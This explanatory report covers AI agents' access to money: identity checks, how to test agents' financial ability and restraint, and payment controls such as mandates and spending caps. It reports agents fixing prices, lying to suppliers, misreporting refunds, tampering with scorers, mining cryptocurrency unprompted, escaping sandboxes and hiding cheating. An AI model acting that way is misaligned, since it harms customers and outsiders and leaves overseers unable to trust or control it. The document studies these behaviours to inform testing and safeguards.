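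The US government seems unlikely to extend the rules soon. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the thresholds at which banks must report transactions and giving weight to how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A ten-year relationship is good evidence about the customer, but it would be poor evidence about an agent that the customer gave the login to last week.

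If KYC duties were broadened to deal with agents, companies would mostly collect more documents from people whose names they already have. A cheaper first step would be to require account holders to declare when an agent operates their account. Dishonest people would ignore the requirement, but many others would comply, and companies would have grounds to suspend accounts run by undeclared agents. Know Your Agent proposals go further by adding checks on which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority.

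## How to test what an agent would do with access to money

A company might know which agent is using an account, and for whom, without knowing what the agent would do with the money in it. Testers can partly find out by giving the agent a task, a wallet and a reason to misuse the money, then recording what it does.

### Ability, inclination and restraint

Suppose a hotel has an agent sort its guests' emails, and the agent can also reach a wallet that holds $300 for refunds. The manager would want to know about the agent's ability, inclination and restraint. Ability is whether the agent could obtain money if it tried, for example by trading with the $300 or finding paid work. Inclination is whether it tries without being asked. Restraint is whether it keeps to a limit, such as a rule against spending more than $20 without approval, when breaking the limit would bring in more money.

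A single score cannot measure all three. If the wallet still holds $300 after a test, the agent may have been unable to trade, may never have tried, or may have passed up a profitable trade because it would have broken the $20 limit. An agent that was only unable to trade could become a problem with the next model upgrade. A high balance is also ambiguous, because the agent may have earned the money honestly or kept refunds it owed to guests.

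Different people also need different tests. Marino and Juels want developers to test before release whether an agent can use a blockchain. Testing that ability matters most if criminals might direct the agent. A shopper about to give an agent their card cares more about whether it will show restraint in spending.

### The 2023 ARC Evals study

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals, now called METR, carried out an early study of ability, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They wanted to know how close AI models were to making money, buying computing power with it and running copies of themselves. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and had each attempt 12 tasks once. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. The hardest tasks included stealing a student's university password with a fraudulent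 email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt to steal the password, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student.

The student had agreed to take part, and human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world. They redirected any fraudulent emails to themselves and replied as the student might have. When an agent refused, they replaced the refusal with a statement that it would go ahead, then let it continue. They did this ten times in one run of the email task. This was a sensible way to measure ability, but the refusals it replaced were the study's best evidence of restraint.

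Most tasks came with the necessary accounts, partly because the agents often failed to open them themselves. None of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn anything, including the one involving a Bitcoin wallet, which was empty.

Models have since become far more capable, and Coinbase's AgentKit gives agents ready-made tools for creating wallets, so the Bitcoin task would now reveal little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. For current models, it is more useful to test how much money they can make and how they make it.

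### Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench, a test by the safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent spends a simulated year setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

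Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in February 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 that summer. That is a large profit, but less than a fifth of what a skilled person could have made.

The agents often behaved badly. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 lied and cheated after being told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". That instruction almost invites an agent to break rules, so the result is weak evidence of whether the agent would seek money unprompted, but the test does measure its restraint under pressure.

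Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* says that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs suspects that it earned less because of a memory problem rather than its honesty. At its highest effort setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of the business more than twice as often.

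According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which models operate rival machines. TechFeed reports average balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 waited a week to reveal that it had broken an agreement with Kimi K3.

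According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 also invented quotes from suppliers' competitors, and proposed something similar to price-fixing after recognising that price-fixing could be illegal. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If that total also covers six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $109 a run on refunds, or 1.5% of its final balance. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, so an agent did not need to ignore customers to succeed.

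The agents could report problems to a simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and no action followed. The test therefore shows how Opus 5 behaved when nobody intervened, and the model may behave better under a manager who does. Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 5 was less deceptive than the company's other recent models. Both results could be right, because a model that is honest in a standard audit may still be dishonest when competing for profit.

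### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let agents run a real shop. In the first trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, though this looks more like an error than an attempt at fraud.

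The second phase used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. By December 2025 it had shops in three cities, and its loss-making weeks had largely stopped. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. The second agent denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

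Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Testers should record mistakes like these separately from deliberate violations. An agent that doesn't know a law may only need better information, whereas Opus 5 had recognised the legal problem.

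Not every real-world trial went well. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom, and Futurism reports that their shop started with $1,000 and failed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, but the sales figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.

### Cryptocurrency mining by ROME

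The shopkeeping agents had instructions to make money. ROME, an AI agent developed at Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency without such instructions. Mining means doing calculations that help run a blockchain in return for new coins.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. This happened during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. In another case, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. The task instructions did not call for either action, and the tasks did not require them. The developers began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of mining. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker,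 but the alerts recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects", which combines two explanations. If the mining was instrumental, the agent had some further use for the coins. If it was a side effect, the agent may just have been trying out commands. Logs showing that the agent started the mining are not enough to tell which explanation is right. An experiment could help if the agent could spend the coins on something useful in some runs, while the coins were worthless in others. If it mined equally often in both, money would probably not be the reason.

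ROME is good evidence that an agent can start acquiring money without being asked to. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because models try many unusual actions during training and developers then try to train the bad ones away. ROME's developers responded by building a set of safety examples for testing and further training.

### How often current agents cheat

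The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures restraint more systematically. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
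| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a tester asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and that the margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could be from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide a range to distinguish it reliably from Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

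These rates don't measure financial misconduct. An agent that cheats on a file-storage task might be honest with money, or the reverse. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and that scenario might be the one that resembles its job.

### Designing a test

To separate the three measures, testers can give the hotel's agent several versions of the same job in a simulated hotel.

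| Version | What the agent is told | What money can do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | Make as much as possible by lawful means | It is the goal | Ability |
| No shortcut | Sort the emails | Nothing useful | Inclination when money does not help |
| Shortcut | Sort the emails | A $25 tool would finish the job sooner | Inclination when money helps |
| Limit | Sort the emails and spend no more than $20 | The same $25 tool | Restraint |
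| Cheap tool | Sort the emails and spend no more than $20 | The tool costs $15 | Whether the agent finds the tool worth buying |

The comparisons matter more than any one result. If the agent spends money only when there is a shortcut, it is probably using money as a means to finish the job. If it buys neither the $25 tool nor the $15 one, it was never tempted to exceed the limit, so staying within it isn't evidence of restraint.

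The simulated payment rails should charge realistic fees and sometimes refuse transactions. An agent that sells a gift card code should receive less than its face value, and one that sells a large amount of an obscure token should push down the price. The simulated exchange should turn away customers without identity documents, and the simulated game publisher should ban accounts that look automated. The testers can then record whether the agent stops, asks its principal for help or looks for a workaround. They don't need to let the workaround succeed.

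Testers should count every cost against revenue, including money the agent owes. Suppose an agent takes $400 in sales, pays $60 in fees, owes $50 in refunds and costs $320 to run. Its account shows $340, but it has lost $30. Counting the unpaid refunds as profit would reward the agent for ignoring customers. Testers should also keep the accounts themselves. In Project Vend, the chief executive agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000, then miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55.

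Testers have to state limits clearly, or a violation may only show that the agent misunderstood. Clear limits reduce cheating but do not end it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. Cheating also inflated the models' scores. Under the basic instructions, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

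People need to review the runs, because agents' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Software can spot a payment over the $20 limit, but an invented quote from a competitor looks like any other business email. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the runs as well as those the software flags.

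Testing an agent alone may also miss how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the hotel plans to use ten agents that share notes, the test should use the same setup.

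### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent keeps to the $20 limit in every one of 300 runs. Its true violation rate may still be above zero, because a rare violation might not have come up. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

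p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Testers need about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that violations happen less than once in 1,000 tasks. Even that would not be very reassuring for a popular product. If 10 million people each gave an agent one such task a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 violations a day.

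Most published tests are far too small to show that violations are rare. Five runs are standard on Vending-Bench, and five runs without a violation would leave open a violation rate of up to 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation 3/n is too crude for so few runs.) Kouremetis's 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and instructions. A model that never cheated in its 23 runs under the strictest instructions could still have a true cheating rate of about 12%.

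If the agent breaks the limit once in 300 runs, the upper bound on its violation rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If testers then change the agent to fix that case, they should repeat the whole test rather than rerun the one case and report 300 clean runs.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every violation. If they catch only 80%, the bound from 300 apparently clean runs rises to 1.25%. It also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running the email task 3,000 times would show a lot about how the agent sorts emails at that hotel, but very little about how it would trade cryptocurrency.

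Long tasks make large samples expensive. 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 at $5 each, but up to $450,000 at the $150 cap that Fable 5 had for each project in the Remote Labor Index. Testers can save money by starting most runs just before the decision that matters, such as when the agent first sees the price of the tool. They would still need some full runs, in case the agent behaves differently after weeks of simulated work.

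### Recognising a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that its vending machine business was a simulation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results make it look safer than it is. It might behave worse in a test if it treats lying to a simulated supplier as part of a game.

According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' chief executive argues that people should not dismiss bad behaviour because it happened in a simulation, since nobody has established whether models can tell a test from real work the way people can tell a video game from life. That uncertainty is a fair reason to take violations seriously, but it also makes runs without violations harder to trust.

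Reviewers can compare runs in which the agent mentions a simulation with runs in which it does not. This is only a partial check, because an agent might notice the simulation without writing that down. Records from real work are a better check. If an agent invents quotes when dealing with real suppliers but never does so in a test, the test has missed that behaviour. Project Vend was partly an attempt to find behaviour that simulations miss.

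### Simulated identity checks

A simulated identity check that is easier or harder to pass than a real one can distort a measure of an agent's ability. If the simulated check accepts any name, the test will overstate agents' ability to open accounts. A test in which the check rejects every agent will not cover the common case where a person passes the check and then hands over the login.

Testers can report two results, one for an agent with a verified account and one for an agent without, rather than guess whether the agent would have one. If an agent makes $40 a week with its principal's account and nothing without it, its income depends on that person, which a single average of $20 would hide. Neither result requires testing whether an agent can defeat a real identity check.

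### Harm to outsiders

Tests on real systems can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both companies had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

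*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) states the objection to such tests in its title. It starts with an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, unable to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The tampering harmed nobody, but Ward argues that the same behaviour later affected companies that had not agreed to be tested. The objection is right about tests that could defraud a real shop or spam real people. It is much weaker against a test in which every shop is simulated or every customer has agreed to take part.

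The first Project Vend trial had many of the right precautions. Its customers were Anthropic employees, Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. In the second phase, the agent could not pay for anything itself and had to ask a person to make each purchase.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that an agent can escape an environment its developers thought was sealed. A simulated test should therefore contain no working card numbers, wallet keys or account logins, so that an agent that escapes has no money from the test to spend.

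## Ways to restrict agents' access to money

Tests can show that an agent rarely misuses money, but they can't prove that it never will, so limits on its access to money have to work even when it misbehaves. The agent's developer or principal can set some of these limits, and payment companies, the platforms where agents earn money, and governments can set others.

A measure that prevents one kind of unwanted spending by an agent may do nothing about other kinds. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a florist might order 500 vases when she wanted 50. It might fall for a fraudulent web page and pay a fake supplier. Or it might go against her wishes and use her money for its own purposes, such as renting a server to run a copy of itself.

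### Limits set by the developer or principal

The simplest measure is to give an agent no means of payment unless its job requires one. The developer also has to limit which accounts, websites and computers the agent can reach. If the agent's browser is logged in to a shop with a saved card, the agent can still buy things, and if it can run code, it can create a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware without needing anyone's card.

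If the agent needs to pay for things, telling it not to overspend is weak protection, because it might misunderstand the instruction, be tricked into breaking it or ignore it. Gong recommends placing firm limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent fails. These can include spending caps, a list of approved payees, set hours for payments and a way to cancel the agent's access.

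A list of approved payees would stop the agent from paying the fake supplier, but not from ordering 500 vases from the usual one. It would also stop an agent from paying a hosting company directly for a server. The list needs to be narrow, since approving a large marketplace approves everyone who sells there.

Human approval can catch all three problems if the florist sees what she is paying for. The approval screen should show the items, price and payee from the order itself, because a tricked or disobedient agent could misdescribe them. She may stop reading the requests if there are too many. Having another AI agent approve them isn't reliable. In Project Vend, for example, the chief executive agent approved most requests to treat customers leniently.

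Gong suggests matching oversight to risk. The agent could make small payments to approved sellers on its own. A person would have to approve payments to new payees, unusual amounts and changes to the wallet's permissions. The agent's access would be suspended after a serious anomaly.

### A spending rule in numbers

The florist sets three limits, which her wallet provider enforces:

- **Approval threshold:** the agent must ask her before making any payment over $40.
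- **Per-payment cap:** the wallet refuses any payment over $100, even if she approves it.
- **Daily cap:** the wallet refuses any payment that would bring spending over the past 24 hours to more than $200.

The agent can make five $40 payments a day without asking. If she checks the account every N days, the most she can lose before she notices is

greatest loss = N × daily cap

This leaves out payments she approves by mistake. If she also sets a total budget, the most she can lose is the budget or N × daily cap, whichever is smaller.

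| When she checks | Greatest loss |
|---|---|
| Every day | $200 |
| After a three-day weekend | $600 |
| Once a week | $1,400 |
| Once a week, with a total budget of $500 | $500 |

The formula leaves out the approval threshold and the per-payment cap because an agent can split a large sum into small payments. They still help catch honest mistakes. At $1.50 per vase, an order for 50 ($75) needs her approval, and the wallet refuses an order for 500 ($750). The daily cap and the total budget matter more against a tricked or disobedient agent, which is more likely to keep its payments under the threshold.

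Small details can change how much the florist loses. If the daily cap reset at midnight, the agent could spend $200 just before and another $200 just after, so she could find a loss of $400 at her daily morning check. If she had ten agents with separate caps, they could spend a total of $2,000 a day. An alert for every payment might come too late, because an agent could make all five payments before she looked at her phone.

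These spending limits don't cap the harm an agent can do with the money. For example, a $40 server could send spam to thousands of people.

### From a signed mandate to a payment

The florist's wallet can enforce her spending limits, but a seller cannot tell from a card payment what she told the agent to buy. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

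AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has authorised. The seller receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies receive a payment mandate covering the money. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only the buyer's conditions, and "closed" once it applies to a particular order.

Suppose the florist wants 50 vases for no more than $75 and doesn't want to be interrupted when the agent finds them. Based on the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go as follows:

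1. The agent drafts open mandates that state the item, the quantity, the acceptable sellers, the maximum price and the card.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows her these terms. She approves them with a security check such as a fingerprint scan, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates. They name the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The agent finds a seller, whose system signs the details of the order.
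4. The agent creates closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that looks after her card, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the payment mandates against her limits. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the seller the token and the checkout mandates. The seller checks that the order meets her conditions and asks its payment processor to take the money.
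7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the seller then issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to carry out the checks. It treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent outsiders from manipulating agents. A tricked agent might still choose poor vases, but it should not be able to spend more than $75 or buy from a seller the florist has not approved.

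The seller's check gives no protection if the seller is the fraudster, so the payment company also has to check the payee. If the florist allowed any seller, a fake one could take the full $75.

A disobedient agent could also try to use one open mandate for several orders at once. AP2 forbids this but relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent it, and payment companies "may" reject the duplicates. It would be safer if they always did, because a disobedient agent might have bypassed that software.

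Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google, called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026) announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, describes a chain of signatures. The card provider vouches for a key on the customer's device for about a year. The customer signs the agent's limits with that key, and those limits last from 24 hours to 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase with a signature that is valid for about five minutes.

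Mastercard's scheme lets software enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but it includes a product's brand, colour and size only for information. An agent that bought blue vases instead of clear ones could therefore pass every automatic check.

#### Cancelling a mandate

If the florist changes her mind, she needs a way to cancel the mandate before the agent uses it. AP2 recommends giving mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. One example in its documentation expires after an hour, which is too short for an agent waiting weeks for a price to fall. AP2 also recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover managing them through other companies' approval screens.

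Deleting a mandate from the agent's app might not stop a disobedient agent that had kept a copy. The florist would be safer cancelling the mandate with the company that issues the payment tokens, because that company can refuse to issue one. If the company has already issued a token, it would have to cancel that too. Once the seller has the money, the florist needs a refund.

### Know Your Agent

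A mandate shows what an agent may buy, but a bank or seller may also want to know which agent it is dealing with. Know Your Agent is a set of proposed checks for this purpose. Gong divides it into five:

- **Identity:** which agent is this, who operates it, and which person or company stands behind it?
- **Capability:** which model and tools does it use, and what can it do?
- **Authority:** which accounts may it use, for what, and up to what limit?
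- **Provenance:** which instruction, data and software led to this payment?
- **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, cancel its access or put things right after a loss?

It is easy to confuse what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. The florist's agent may be able to trade cryptocurrency, but that does not mean she has allowed it to. The checks also need repeating because, as Gong points out, a new version of a model can change the risk even when the wallet's limits stay the same.

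Banks already verify their customers' identities. If a customer's AI agent also identifies itself truthfully, the bank knows that a program is operating the account, which program it is, and what the customer has authorised it to do. The bank can then suspend the agent without closing the account. If the same agent makes the same mistake for 500 customers, the bank can also recognise a single fault and contact the developer instead of investigating each customer separately.

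Knowing an agent's identity does not show that the agent is honest or that nobody has tricked it. Registration alone may mean very little. Gong cites a study of blockchain registries that found many registered agents were placeholders rather than working agents.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, covers part of the identity check. Visa presents it as a way for merchants to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its request to a shop's website. In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature has an expiry time and a unique code that stops anyone from reusing the signature. The shop or its web provider then checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

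This helps honest agents get into shops that block bots. An agent that wanted to hide could leave out the signature and use the florist's browser, posing as her. Shops couldn't refuse all unsigned visitors without turning away most human customers too.

### Monitoring and delaying payments

Banks look for payments that differ from a customer's usual behaviour. An agent that shops at 3 am and makes dozens of small purchases can look like a thief, even if it is doing its job. If the bank knows that an agent made the payments, it can compare them with that agent's history instead.

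Even good monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose agents make a million payments a day and 1,000 of those payments are fraudulent. A system that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged payments will be fraudulent. Blocking all flagged payments would be a nuisance, but delaying them for a few hours would affect only about 1% of payments and give customers time to respond.

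Delays suit large payments and new payees, but make little sense for a one-cent web page that an agent needs immediately. They help only if somebody uses the time to check the payment. The florist would probably notice an order for 500 vases, but an agent renting a cheap server might choose a seller and price that look routine, so a check could miss it.

Card companies can refund a payment after a dispute, but ordinary cryptocurrency payments are final, so a wallet needs to delay a payment before sending it. Marino and Juels also propose extending blockchain fraud detection systems to look for harmful agents, and adding "kill switches" to smart contracts. A kill switch could stop a pyramid scheme after its creator had disappeared, but users would have to trust whoever holds it with power over their money.

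### Limits where agents earn money

A game publisher or gig platform can place a payout hold on an agent's earnings, releasing the money only after a set period. If the agent turns out to have cheated a client or farmed gold with a bot, the company can cancel the payout instead of trying to recover the money.

Payout holds also make it harder for an agent to cover its own running costs. An agent that costs $24 a day to run needs $336 to keep running through a 14-day hold before its first payout. A sponsor could easily cover this, but an agent without one would need savings. The same hold would hurt a human freelancer with rent to pay, so platforms should keep holds short for accounts with a good record. That would create an incentive to buy or borrow such accounts, which platforms would have to watch for.

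A transfer limit slows the movement of value between accounts. It is weak if new accounts are free, because 100 accounts can move 100 times as much as one. Roblox's limit is stronger because each sender needs a paid subscription. A verified cash-out requires a person to collect the money, and that person can be questioned about it. This stops an agent from cashing out alone, but not with a human accomplice.

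None of this would have much effect on the florist's agent, which spends money but doesn't earn any. It matters more for agents that sell their work.

### Friction in the environment

Qu and colleagues suggest changing the environment in which agents operate, since an agent can avoid a rule by moving to another company or country. Companies could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, make fully automated participation more expensive, and protect sensitive places with tests such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from programs).

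Friction could be particularly effective against agents that copy themselves. By Qu and colleagues' criterion, a group of copies persists if it creates new ones faster than defenders remove them. As an invented example, suppose each copy has $2 a day left after running costs and a new copy costs $10 to start. Each copy can then pay for 0.2 new ones aday, so the group grows even if hosting companies remove 10% of the copies each day. If the companies also require a $30 deposit, which they keep when they remove a copy for abuse, a new copy costs $40 and the group shrinks because each copy can pay for only 0.05 new ones a day.

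An honest customer with one server would get the $30 back. But the deposit works only if most hosting companies require it, since an agent can move to one that doesn't. CAPTCHAs are cruder, because they would obstruct the florist's honest agent, and a disobedient agent could pay a person to solve them.

### Separate economies for agents

A more ambitious idea is to let agents trade in their own economy. In the 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomasev of Google DeepMind and colleagues call this a "sandbox economy". They ask whether people design it or it emerges by itself, and how easily value can move between it and the human economy. They think the world is heading towards an unplanned agent economy that is closely connected to the human one.

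In a strictly separate economy, the florist's agent might earn credits that it could spend on data or computing power but not withdraw as dollars. The credits would be closed-loop value, like a Steam balance. If agents' trading caused a crash, people's bank accounts would be safe. Tomasev and colleagues also suggest giving each user's agent the same starting amount of a special currency, so that agents could compete for scarce resources on equal terms.

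It is hard to decide what the credits should buy. A florist's agent needs to be able to buy vases, but if it can also buy computing power, it could use that to run copies of itself. People would also have a reason to sell credits for dollars outside the system, as players do with game gold. Game publishers can punish real-money trading, but twenty years of gold farming suggest it is hard to eliminate.

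Separation is more practical inside a company. Gong describes a financial firm whose approved agents buy services from one another using budgets and internal accounting entries. The firm can see every transaction, and no money has to leave the firm. This wouldn't restrict agents outside the firm, but it would let the firm find problems before giving its own agents real money.

### Which measures need the agent's cooperation

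A measure that depends on the agent's cooperation can prevent mistakes, but it is a poor defence against an agent trying to get money for itself.

| Measure | Agent that makes a mistake | Agent tricked by an outsider | Agent that wants money for itself | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to overspend | Helps if clear | The outsider may override it | The agent may ignore it | Yes |
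| No means of payment | Prevents the payment | Prevents the payment | The agent has to find other money | No |
| Spending caps in the wallet | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit what it can take from that wallet | No |
| Approved payees | Allow wrong orders from approved sellers | Block fake suppliers | Block direct payments to others | No |
| Human approval | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the person recognises the fraud | The agent may stay below the threshold | No, if the order details come from the seller |
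| Signed mandates | Block orders outside the terms | Block orders outside the terms | Block most misuse, but duplicates may get through | Partly |
| Agent credentials | Help trace the fault | Help trace the fault | The agent may pose as a person | Yes, unless sellers refuse unsigned visitors |
| Monitoring and delays | Catch unusual orders | Catch some fraud | May miss small, routine payments | No |
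| Payout holds and transfer limits | Give time to correct errors | Give time to stop a theft | Slow it down | No |
| Verified cash-out | Little effect | Help trace the money | Requires a human accomplice | No |
| Friction | Little effect | Little effect | Makes copying expensive | No |
| Separate economy | Keeps losses inside | Keeps losses inside | The agent can still buy what others sell there | No |

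Measures that don't need the agent's cooperation still depend on people's cooperation. A cap fails if the principal raises it whenever the agent asks, and an identity check on cash-outs fails if someone uses their own passport to collect the money for the agent.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Mandates provide evidence in a dispute but don't settle it. AP2 and Mastercard's draft both leave the details of resolving disputes outside their specifications. Who pays still depends on card networks, contracts and courts.

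If the florist's agent buys ugly vases within her limits, she should normally bear the cost, unless the seller accepts returns or the agent's developer made a promise it didn't keep. She chose the limits and would have benefited from a good purchase. If the agent spends $150 when her limit is $75, the company that should have rejected the payment has a much weaker case for charging her.

Responsibility for fraud losses is harder to assign because the person who caused the loss has usually disappeared. Developers have less reason to make agents resistant to tricks if users always pay, and users have less reason to set sensible limits if developers always do. A reasonable compromise would be for the user to pay a small fixed amount and for either the agent's provider or the payment company to pay the rest, depending on whose safeguard failed. Both can spread the cost over many customers and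 fix the weakness for everyone.

A disobedient agent may also harm people who never agreed to deal with it. Qu and colleagues explain that the law usually holds developers, deployers or operators liable, because it doesn't treat software as a legal actor. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of an AI chatbot. Responsibility is harder to trace if an agent has copied itself and changed its own strategies for months.

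Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's. A victim could then sue the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But a developer could use this to avoid liability. If an agent with a $1,000 bond caused $50,000 of damage, its victims would be left with $49,000 in losses while its developer kept the profits. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while holding liable the people who help deploy it or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This is the better approach, though it recovers little if the agent holds Bitcoin and nobody can find the people behind it.

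### Whether every agent needs an identified principal

The central dispute is whether agents should be able to access money only through an identified principal. Supporters want someone to be responsible for every agent that can pay, so that a victim would know whom to sue and a bank could ask a person to explain a strange payment. Gong argues that financial systems can recognise agents as actors without treating them as legal persons, and that the person or institution behind an agent should remain accountable.

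Such a rule would change little for most consumers, because people who shop with Muse or ChatGPT Wallet already pay with cards in their own names. The rule would mainly affect agents with self-custodied wallets, which are also the most likely to end up with no person in charge.

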